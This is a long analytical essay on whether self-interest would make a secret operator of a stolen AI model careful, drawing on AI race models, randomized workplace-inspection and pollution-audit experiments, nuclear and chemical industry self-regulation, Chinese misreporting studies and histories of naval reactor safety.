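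Hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, each developer's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment, so a developer that breaks away from pacing can build a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers used above, pacing lasts only if this delay is no longer than about 4 months at a hazard of 0.11, 22 months at 0.15, and four and a half years at 0.2. A secret operator tries to stay hidden for as long as it can. It is probably also more tempted to break away than a developer in the extension, because it benefits from its model while hidden, whereas that developer gains nothing until deployment.

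Above the upper cutoff, however, pacing remains an equilibrium no matter how long progress stays hidden. The danger is then so great that each developer prefers to hold back even though it can't check on the other. This is the best theoretical support in the race literature for relying on a secret operator's self-interest. But a hazard of 0.25 a year means a 22% chance of ruin within twelve months, and the result depends on the operator knowing that the risk is that high.

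Fudenberg and Koh model the players as profit-seeking firms, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players also cared about losses to society. A government may care more about its citizens than a firm does, but a secret operator does not face the outside pressures that firms do.

Secrecy also prevents a player from showing its rivals that it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which two firms advance until they stop for good, and the hazard comes from developing the technology further. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the growth in profit from a further advance. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain.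 The paper also considers firms that suspect their rival of being a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in ruin. A secret operator that halted its programme out of fear could not prove this to its rivals without admitting that the programme existed.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure competitive pressure. In the paper, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Racing labs take 18 months to get from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 69 months under a common rule that sets the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

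The difference has two causes. First, a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize that one of the three would win anyway. Second, a disaster at any lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so the rest is an externality.

| | Share of computing power spent on research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
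| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Without the uncounted hazard | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If labs are first made to count the full hazard, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard in effect gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance of the prize, three times its proper weight.

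The catastrophe probabilities are scenario inputs, not estimates. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and repeats the calculation with 25%, in which case the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. The 18 months also come from that example, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose this speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but gives no evidence that real labs would do so.

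If one lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule while the others remain free, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe is still 57%. An operator can also take safety work seriously and use part of the improvement to go faster. If all three labs raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they race faster, and the risk falls to 54%. The same increase under a common rule would bring it down to 4%.

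### Two states and a secret advance

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models rival countries in a way that suits a thief better. The follower can cause a catastrophe itself, and it accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. It starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and theft is an extreme form of that spread.

A leader's caution reduces the risk much less in this setting. In the scenario, which is again not a forecast, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls only to 57% if the leader slows down as far as is worthwhile without losing its lead, and the follower's programme accounts for 33 of those percentage points. Some safety rules increase the global risk. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk, for example, makes its own programme safer but raises the global risk to 97%,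 because the leader slows down late in the race, when the follower can catch up and run an equally powerful system with less safety knowledge.

The paper then examines whether the two countries would keep an agreement to pause. In the illustrative payoffs, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Each country prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. These payoffs already include the chance of catastrophe, which rises from 10% to 20% when one country cheats, but the prospect of sole control outweighs the extra risk.

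Monitoring can change that, even if it is not very reliable. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because the other country would respond by restarting its own programme. Monitoring becomes harder as computing power grows. After two years, the follower could overtake a leader that is still paused in under 6 months instead of 12. In the example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months.

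Theft of a model would make the agreement much more fragile. If both countries pause at the same level of capability, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If the cheating country needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last about 12 months. Inspectors would also have no declared data centre to visit in a state that has never admitted to having the stolen model.

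In the same model, greater danger can weaken deterrence. If a race would carry the scenario's full 80% risk, a leader that discovered the follower's secret advance would rather keep waiting than restart and race. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. This problem lasts for the first six months of the modeled pause, until safety research has made a race less deadly.

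*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar outcome, called Subversion. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards a system far beyond human ability. The stronger state fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, so it pauses. The weaker state sees a small chance of overtaking it, so it races. Both pause only if the weaker state also thinks losing control would be bad enough. A state that steals a model because it has fallen behind is in the weaker state's position.

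### High, shared and believed

Self-interest does restrain players in some of these models, so competition does not always lead to a race to the bottom. In the model of racing and pacing, it restrains even rivals that cannot observe each other, provided the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Roussel and colleagues reach a comparable result for states. If the cost of losing control is high enough, each state does better to pause even if the other races.

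Fear of a disaster slows an operator only if the disaster threatens the operator itself. Suppose a disaster took away only a third of what each player still stood to gain, and the race then continued. In the model of racing and pacing, the hazard would have to be three times as high to have the same effect, so the cutoffs in the example would rise from 0.1 and 0.25 a year to 0.3 and 0.75. An accident that mainly damaged a hospital in another country would take away far less than a third, so race models give no reason to expect that fear of such accidents would slow a thief.

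The players also have to believe in the danger, since they act on the hazard they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters by researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of what the officials who would run a stolen model believe. If the true hazard were 0.3 a year, an operator that knew it would hold back even against a rival that raced, but one that estimated it at 0.08 would race.

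## Field experiments: what outside inspection adds

An employer loses money when a worker gets hurt, because work stops, insurance premiums rise, and people demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. If these losses already made employers take all the care worth taking, a government inspection would change nothing. Inspections are therefore a practical test of the claim that self-interest is enough to make employers careful.

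Simply comparing inspected with uninspected workplaces is misleading, because inspectors tend to go where accidents have just happened. Observational studies of self-regulation have similar problems. Some inspection programmes, however, choose workplaces at random.

### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

California inspectors picked some firms in high-injury industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

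CLEAR, the US Labor Department's service for grading research, rates this evidence as only "moderate". Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which the inspectors drew the firms, so they built the comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors had some discretion, so some of the comparison firms may have been drawn but not inspected. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, and CLEAR concludes that the inspections explain at least part of the difference.

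A larger study avoided the matching problem. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects American workplaces, used to list the sites with the highest injury rates. When a local office could not visit every site on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. The study covered 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Their injury rates were two to four times the national average, and most were factories, warehouses, transport firms or nursing homes.

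According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over four years. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so an inspection reduced these injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The p-value was 0.07. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want 5% or less.

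The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel 2023), estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years, which is much larger than the earlier estimate. The effect of being chosen for inspection barely changed. With an extra year of data, it was a 3.5% reduction (standard error 1.7 percentage points), just statistically significant at the 5% level.

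Most of the difference between the 4% figure and the published 9% comes from inspections in the comparison group, which the 4% figure doesn't account for. By the end of the fifth year, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces chosen in the draw and 28% of those not chosen, so the draw raised the inspection rate by only 50 percentage points. Dividing 3.5% by 0.5 gives an effect of 7% per inspection.

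Johnson and colleagues also compared workplaces whose injury rates were just high enough to put them on one of OSHA's lists with workplaces that just missed it. Those just above the cutoff had about 7% fewer serious injuries the next year (p = 0.02). Together with the results of the random draw, this suggests that the inspections probably had an effect, though its size is uncertain.

All the federal figures rely on injuries that employers reported themselves, so an inspection could in principle have led managers to hide injuries. It could also have led them to record injuries more fully, which would mask a real improvement. When Johnson and colleagues excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, the estimated effect of being chosen rose slightly, to 4%.

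*Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes the researchers' estimate that each inspection benefited society by about $125,000, roughly 35 times what it cost OSHA. The estimate leaves out what firms spent on making their workplaces safer, and it counts avoided losses to workers and the public as well as to the employer.

### How much of the work self-interest does

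One could also read these studies as showing that inspectors add little to what employers already do, since a 9% reduction leaves 91% of the injuries. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, stresses employers' financial incentives and cites an estimate that workers' compensation insurance reduces workplace deaths by 22%. But American states generally require employers to carry this insurance, so the government has already made employers bear more of the harm, whereas no law requires a secret operator to insure the hospitals that its AI model might damage.

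The effect of inspection may also depend on workplace size. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that OSHA inspections prevented injuries at small workplaces, especially non-union ones with fewer than a hundred workers, but had no detectable effect at those with more than 250. One possible reason is that large employers have their own safety staff. If so, this weakens the case for outside inspection of a large intelligence service, which could afford a good internal safety team.

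*Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) lists several reasons inspections might work. An inspector may make a firm fix violations, lead managers to expect more enforcement, draw their attention to safety, or teach them something. A secret operator's own inspectors could draw attention to safety and teach managers some of the same things, but the operator would have no outside enforcement to fear.

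The federal data show no effect from the threat of inspection alone. Being just above a cutoff raised a workplace's chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points, yet among uninspected workplaces, those just above the cutoff had about as many injuries as those just below. However, managers could hardly have responded to the threat, because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year.

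The 2017 study also found that an inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries at the same firm's other sites by 2.2%, and at those in the same region by 7.7%. It detected no effect on neighbouring firms. Managers may have passed on what they had learned, which an agency could also do after an internal inspection. But the firm also had more reason to fear further inspections, because OSHA could prioritise its other sites for inspection after finding a serious violation at one of them.

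### Auditors who depend on the company they check

An experiment in India tested what happens when the organisation under inspection hires the inspector. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

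Almost nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the likely cost of the required measurements, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the Board, that changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Instead of letting these plants choose their auditor, the researchers assigned one at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

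The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

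The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, so better auditors do not explain the change. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired it.

More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell clearly, but air pollution did not.

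The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

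Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor who needs the plant's business next year still gains from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody occasionally checks the readings, and higher pay without checks would give auditors no added reason to report accurately.

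### A test office inside a secret programme

A state agency that tests a stolen AI model in-house picks and pays its own testers, much as the Gujarat plants hired their own auditors. The experiment suggests such testers will tend to report what their employer wants, even if they are competent and the rules forbid false reports.

The Gujarat plants wanted to mislead the Board, and other people suffered most of the harm from their pollution. An agency, however, can have good reason to want the truth, as when its director needs to know whether a model will corrupt the agency's own files. The comparison with the plants fits better when the report goes to a minister who could stop the programme, or when the question is whether the model might damage somebody else's network, because the director can then gain from a favourable report even if it is false.

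A government could also copy much of the Gujarat reform without making anything public. It could randomly assign testers from another ministry, pay them from a budget the agency does not control, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The reform cost only about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300. It changed who controlled the auditors, and the public did not need to see their reports, which is a serious argument against treating secrecy and dishonest testing as the same problem.

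It would be hard to find someone to run such a system in secret. In Gujarat, a court had ordered the audits, and a regulator separate from the plants helped improve them. In a secret programme, someone above the agency would have to know about the stolen model and want honest reports about it. If the head of government approved the theft and is counting on the results, the testers may be independent of the agency but still depend on a person who wants good news. Random assignment also requires several qualified teams. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but each extra team in a secret programme makes a leak more likely.

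### From factories to stolen models

In the American studies, inspections had small and uncertain effects on injuries, where the employer bears much of the cost. The effects on pollution in Gujarat, where outsiders bear most of the harm, were larger. This fits the economics of externalities, and an accident in a foreign computer network is more like pollution than like an injury to an employee. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the studies took place in different countries and measured different outcomes, and the American studies tested the effect of a visit while the Indian one tested a better kind of audit.

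None of these studies removed external scrutiny altogether. American workplaces that were not chosen could still be inspected later, and the Gujarat plants in the old system still faced the Board's own inspectors. The results show what extra or better scrutiny adds. Removing all scrutiny, as secrecy does, could have a larger effect.

The studies also cover common harms. The American workplaces that were not chosen averaged about 4.6 serious injuries a year, so their managers had regular reminders that something was wrong. An operator worried about a single catastrophic failure would get no such reminders. Outside experts might then be more useful, but they too would have few past accidents to learn from. An experiment could not easily settle the question, since detecting a 3% change in ordinary injuries took thousands of workplaces.

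The inspectors in these studies also had legal power. OSHA can fine employers, and about a tenth of the Gujarat plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. The evidence is therefore stronger for regulators who can impose penalties than for outside researchers or journalists, who can only publish what they find. All the subjects were businesses that the authorities knew about and could enter. The experiments don't show whether a secret state body would respond less to criticism, because nobody could punish it, or more, because any outside attention would threaten its secret.

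## Statistics on self-regulation and hidden accidents

The best statistical evidence that self-interest makes operators careful comes from American nuclear power. For decades, utilities owned the country's reactors and sold electricity at prices that regulators set to cover the utilities' costs. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of the reactors went to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would save money by neglecting safety.

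*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that stayed with utilities. A nationwide trend would affect both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them. Emergency events (such as sudden unplanned changes in power), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors did not become safer by running less, since Davis and Wolfram, whom Hausman cites, found that the same sales raised output by 10 percentage points.

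Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns a lot while running and nothing while idle. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost little from a shutdown, but an independent company lost the profit. The sale therefore made the operator bear more of the loss from a shutdown, and the operator took more care.

The size of the improvement is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even Lei and Tsai's analysis showed no sign of the decline in safety that critics of the sales had predicted.

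However, an outside regulator oversaw these reactors throughout, and Hausman thinks the result depends on that oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant it considers unsafe, so a safety lapse costs the owner money even if nobody is hurt. Part of the owner's stake in avoiding accidents therefore came from external scrutiny. Hausman also warns that the data cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe, for which owners have only limited liability, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. An intelligence service that plans to replace its stolen model within a year has a similar reason not to fix faults.

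*Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that nuclear reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. Something else about those reactors could explain this correlation, though it holds up with many statistical controls.

### Chemical firms that policed themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than a hundred management practices but required no specific reduction in pollution. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but through the 1990s it never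 did.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what was normal for a plant of that size making similar products. Firms that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, started out dirtier than their competitors and then improved more slowly. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about 2.

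When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. Firms also reported their own emissions, so members could look worse partly because they reported more honestly. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later used statistical methods designed to correct for the kinds of firms that join, and estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants outside the programme.

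*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimated that membership reduced these from 4.3 to 1.3 a year for every hundred plants. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and a different method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 instead of 3.

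Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to how much the firm itself gains. An explosion injures a firm's own workers, destroys its equipment and raises its insurance costs, and closer attention from managers can prevent many explosions at little expense. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment and brings the firm little profit, especially when no law limits the chemical in question. This comparison is more convincing than the one between inspections of American workplaces and audits of Indian factories because it looks at the same programme in the same industry.

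Responsible Care also provides evidence against outside checks. From 2005 its members had to have independent auditors certify their management practices. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) found that membership no longer reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up. They also compared members with similar non-members before and after the certification requirement and found that it had no significant effect on accidents. They suggest this may be because plants already had an interest in preventing accidents. On that reasoning, certification should have helped with pollution, which plants have less interest of their own in preventing, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect there either. Certifying that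 a firm has the right procedures may change little.

King and Lenox suspect that the firms were protecting their shared reputation. Pollution hurt them only when the public noticed it, so they could defend themselves by changing what people thought. A secret operator whose main worry is exposure has the same option. King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which Joseph Rees studied and considered highly successful. That institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and twice passed its findings to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King looks back on this research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and observes that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, along with impartial checks on compliance.

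### Why an official may hide what the state needs to know

The nuclear and chemical studies treat each operator as a single decision-maker. But inside a government, the official who finds a fault may have different interests from the one who can act on it.

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Christopher Hood extended the argument to officials at every level of government in *The Blame Game* (2011). In his account, blame requires that people see a harm as avoidable and hold somebody responsible for it. Officials can therefore protect themselves by changing how the harm looks, making somebody else responsible, or choosing procedures that are easy to defend, none of which makes an accident less likely except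 by chance.

Preventing an accident earns officials little credit because nobody sees what was prevented. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official in a secret programme learns of a fault that has a 10% chance of causing an accident this year. If it does, there is a 30% chance that an inquiry finds out the official knew, which would end in dismissal. Staying silent therefore carries a 3% risk of losing the job. Reporting the fault would halt work that the official's superiors are counting on, and might carry a 20% risk. An official who cares only about keeping the job would stay silent, whether the accident would cost the state ten million dollars or ten billion. Many officials would report the fault anyway, out of duty or fear for other people.

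The obvious remedy is to make accidents costly for officials too. China tried this on a large scale.

### Deaths just below the ceiling

In 2004 the Chinese government began setting yearly ceilings on accidental deaths for each province, with separate ceilings for different kinds of accident. Officials in a province that went over a ceiling would find it harder to get promoted. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the reported deaths with the ceilings.

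Fisman and Wang's test relies on the fact that officials can make accidents rarer but can hardly control the exact number. If the ceiling is 100 deaths, an honest count should come out at 98 about as often as at 102. Instead, they found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, with reported deaths bunched just below it. They reasonably call this "suggestive of manipulation". Real precautions seem unlikely to stop the count so precisely in every category, including accidents that officials have little power to prevent at short notice, though a province close to its limit in December could save lives by shutting its most dangerous mines until January.

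The method shows that somebody probably altered the figures, but not how many deaths went unreported. It cannot detect a province that hides half its deaths and ends up far below the ceiling. It also does not show that the programme failed. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety. Fisman and Wang think incentives at the two levels of government reinforced each other, so the programme may well have produced both fewer deaths and false reports.

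At a secret operator, threatening officials' careers can make them both more careful and more likely to hide accidents. A harsher penalty gives the people responsible for an accident a stronger reason to keep the accident from their superiors.

### Air pollution before and after automatic monitoring

Chinese cities used to report air pollution from monitoring stations whose readings local officials could influence. The central government later automated the stations, on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses these dates to measure how much pollution the earlier reports had left out.

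The study made 654 separate comparisons of reported PM10 (particles no more than ten micrometres across) just before and just after a switch to a new monitor. Reported pollution rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. A city's air changes from day to day with traffic, industry and the weather, but there is no reason for it to become suddenly and permanently dirtier on the day somebody installs a new monitor, so the jump must come mainly from the measurement. If the true level did not change, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the particles.

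The increase varied by city. The American Economic Association, which published the study, reports that the estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities, and that 33 of the positive estimates were statistically significant. The average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. A jump in one city is weak evidence of manipulation, because a new instrument can give different readings from an old one even when nobody has cheated. But Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, which fits manipulation better than a uniform difference between instruments.

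After automation, online searches for face masks and air filters, which are a good predictor of purchases, increased. Residents had presumably bought too little protection before then because the false figures led them to believe the air was cleaner than it was. The head of a secret programme who reads favourable test reports could similarly pay for too little testing.

Together the two Chinese studies are strong evidence that officials misreport harm when accurate figures would hurt them, even when their superiors have set up a system to track it. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. To detect the misreporting, Fisman and Wang needed a known ceiling and a large number of accidents, and Greenstone and colleagues needed a date on which a better method of measurement replaced the old one. Outsiders studying a security service have neither. They don't know how many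 times its AI systems have failed, so they can't calculate what share of the failures it conceals.

### A small programme with attentive leaders

Somebody who trusts a secret operator's self-interest could reply that these studies concern large bureaucracies. A Chinese province has many mines, roads and factories, and each report passes through several offices before it reaches Beijing. A programme built around one stolen model might employ a few dozen people. Its head could talk to the engineers every week, and the minister could ask to see the test results directly. If the programme is important enough to justify the theft, its leaders probably pay close attention to it and may well hear more than the leaders of a provincial safety office do.

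Automation could help them too. The Chinese monitors improved the figures by removing them from local officials' control, and a secret programme could similarly send the model's activity logs straight to a separate office. This would safeguard against an official hiding a failure that the logs record. It would help less with a fault nobody has thought to look for, because no instrument measures the danger of an AI model the way a monitor measures particles in the air.

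A member of a small team would also have more reason to hide a fault than a provincial official has, though less opportunity. In a team of thirty, everyone knows who approved the model and who ran the tests, so admitting a failure implicates a particular person. The leaders' attention helps only if they want to hear bad news, and a minister who approved the theft may not.

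## Histories of state programmes that checked themselves

Several states have built dangerous machines in secret and left the checking to the builders, who had a great deal to lose from an accident. Some of these programmes were very safe, and others had disasters. Such programmes are too few and too different from one another for statistical comparison, but once archives open or a disaster forces an inquiry, historians can find out what the people inside a programme knew, whom they told and what happened next.

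### Two theories of accidents

Historians of such programmes often start from one of two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow put forward the first, normal accidents theory, in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought that some systems would have accidents however hard their managers tried to prevent them. These systems are both complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) explains that an organisation cannot fully meet the demands of both properties, because tight coupling calls for central control, to stop a small mishap from spreading, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the machine.

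High reliability theory came from researchers who studied organisations that handle dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an overview, lists the conditions they consider important, including backup channels for information and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, and study of past accidents and near misses. An organisation could meet all of these conditions without outsiders. If the theory is right, a secret operator could in principle be very safe, but its leaders would have to build such an organisation as well as want one. The safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the theory's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

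In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1993) tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls in formerly secret archives, although the case had seemed to favour high reliability theory because no weapon had exploded by accident and no false alarm had started a war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm at a base in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

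Sagan also examined the 1968 crash near Thule, Greenland, of a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs. The bomber had been circling an early warning radar so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar if contact with it was lost. The bomber caught fire and came down a few miles from the base. If one of its bombs had exploded, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, just as they would have in a Soviet attack, so the air force's safeguard had created a new way to start a war by mistake.

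A defender of high reliability theory can answer that none of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion, because safety devices and sensible people stopped them in time. Sagan gives more of the credit to luck. He also found that the armed forces learned less from the close calls than they could have, partly because the people involved wanted to avoid blame. From the public record alone, the system would have looked almost flawless.

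### American naval reactors

The best evidence that a secretive state body can run dangerous technology safely comes from the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors. Its ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). At the end of 2024 the programme operated 97 reactors and had built up over 7,600 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). If every reactor had carried the same constant risk, this record would make an accident rate above about one in 2,500 reactor-years unlikely.

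The record covers reactors, and the ships themselves have not always been safe. The Navy lost the nuclear submarines *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 people aboard, and *Scorpion* in 1968, with 99. A naval inquiry concluded that a pipe on the *Thresher* had probably burst and that the flooding had led to a reactor shutdown, which left the submarine without the power to climb. The Navy responded with much stricter rules for anything that keeps water out of a submarine. Its own stake in avoiding accidents led it to make this change, as defenders of self-interest expect, but only after the *Thresher* sank.

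The reactor record is partly due to the crew living beside the machine. The programme cites this closeness as one reason its standards for components are stricter than those for civilian plants. An accident could also lose the Navy access to foreign ports. Its nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, which would have reason to turn the ships away if a reactor leaked in a harbour.

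The programme also has people with the authority to object. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it for more than three decades, gave its headquarters the final word on every major technical decision and posted headquarters staff at the laboratories and shipyards. NASA (2003), which studied the programme for lessons for human space flight, found that a critical decision needed the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager. Staff could reach the director quickly, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to seek out objections. These practices make it less likely that warnings are lost before they reach the top. The description may be somewhat flattering, since a representative of Naval Reactors helped write it and vouched for its accuracy.

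Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, took a more sceptical look after allegations of unsafe practices. GAO (1991) examined the programme's two laboratories and its land-based training reactors, but not the ships. It reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. The programme's field offices had carried out 919 audits in three years. In a single month of 1989, the Idaho site recorded 199 faults in its handling of radiation, nearly all of them minor. Contractors told the auditors that they deliberately pursued small faults to prevent large ones.

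This record does not show that internal checks are enough, because the programme also had a good deal of external scrutiny, despite its legal exemption from civilian licensing. It asked the civilian nuclear regulator and the regulator's expert advisers to review reactor designs, and it changed one training reactor after the regulator worried about how much radiation an accident there might release. One laboratory checked 360 of the regulator's notices about faults in civilian reactors and found that 30 applied to its own reactors. The Environmental Protection Agency also surveyed harbours that nuclear ships used. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the agency's results agreed with the Navy's.

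Much of this review was voluntary, which supports the claim that an operator with enough at stake will seek out criticism. But a secret operator that had stolen its model could hardly ask the developer to review its plans for it.

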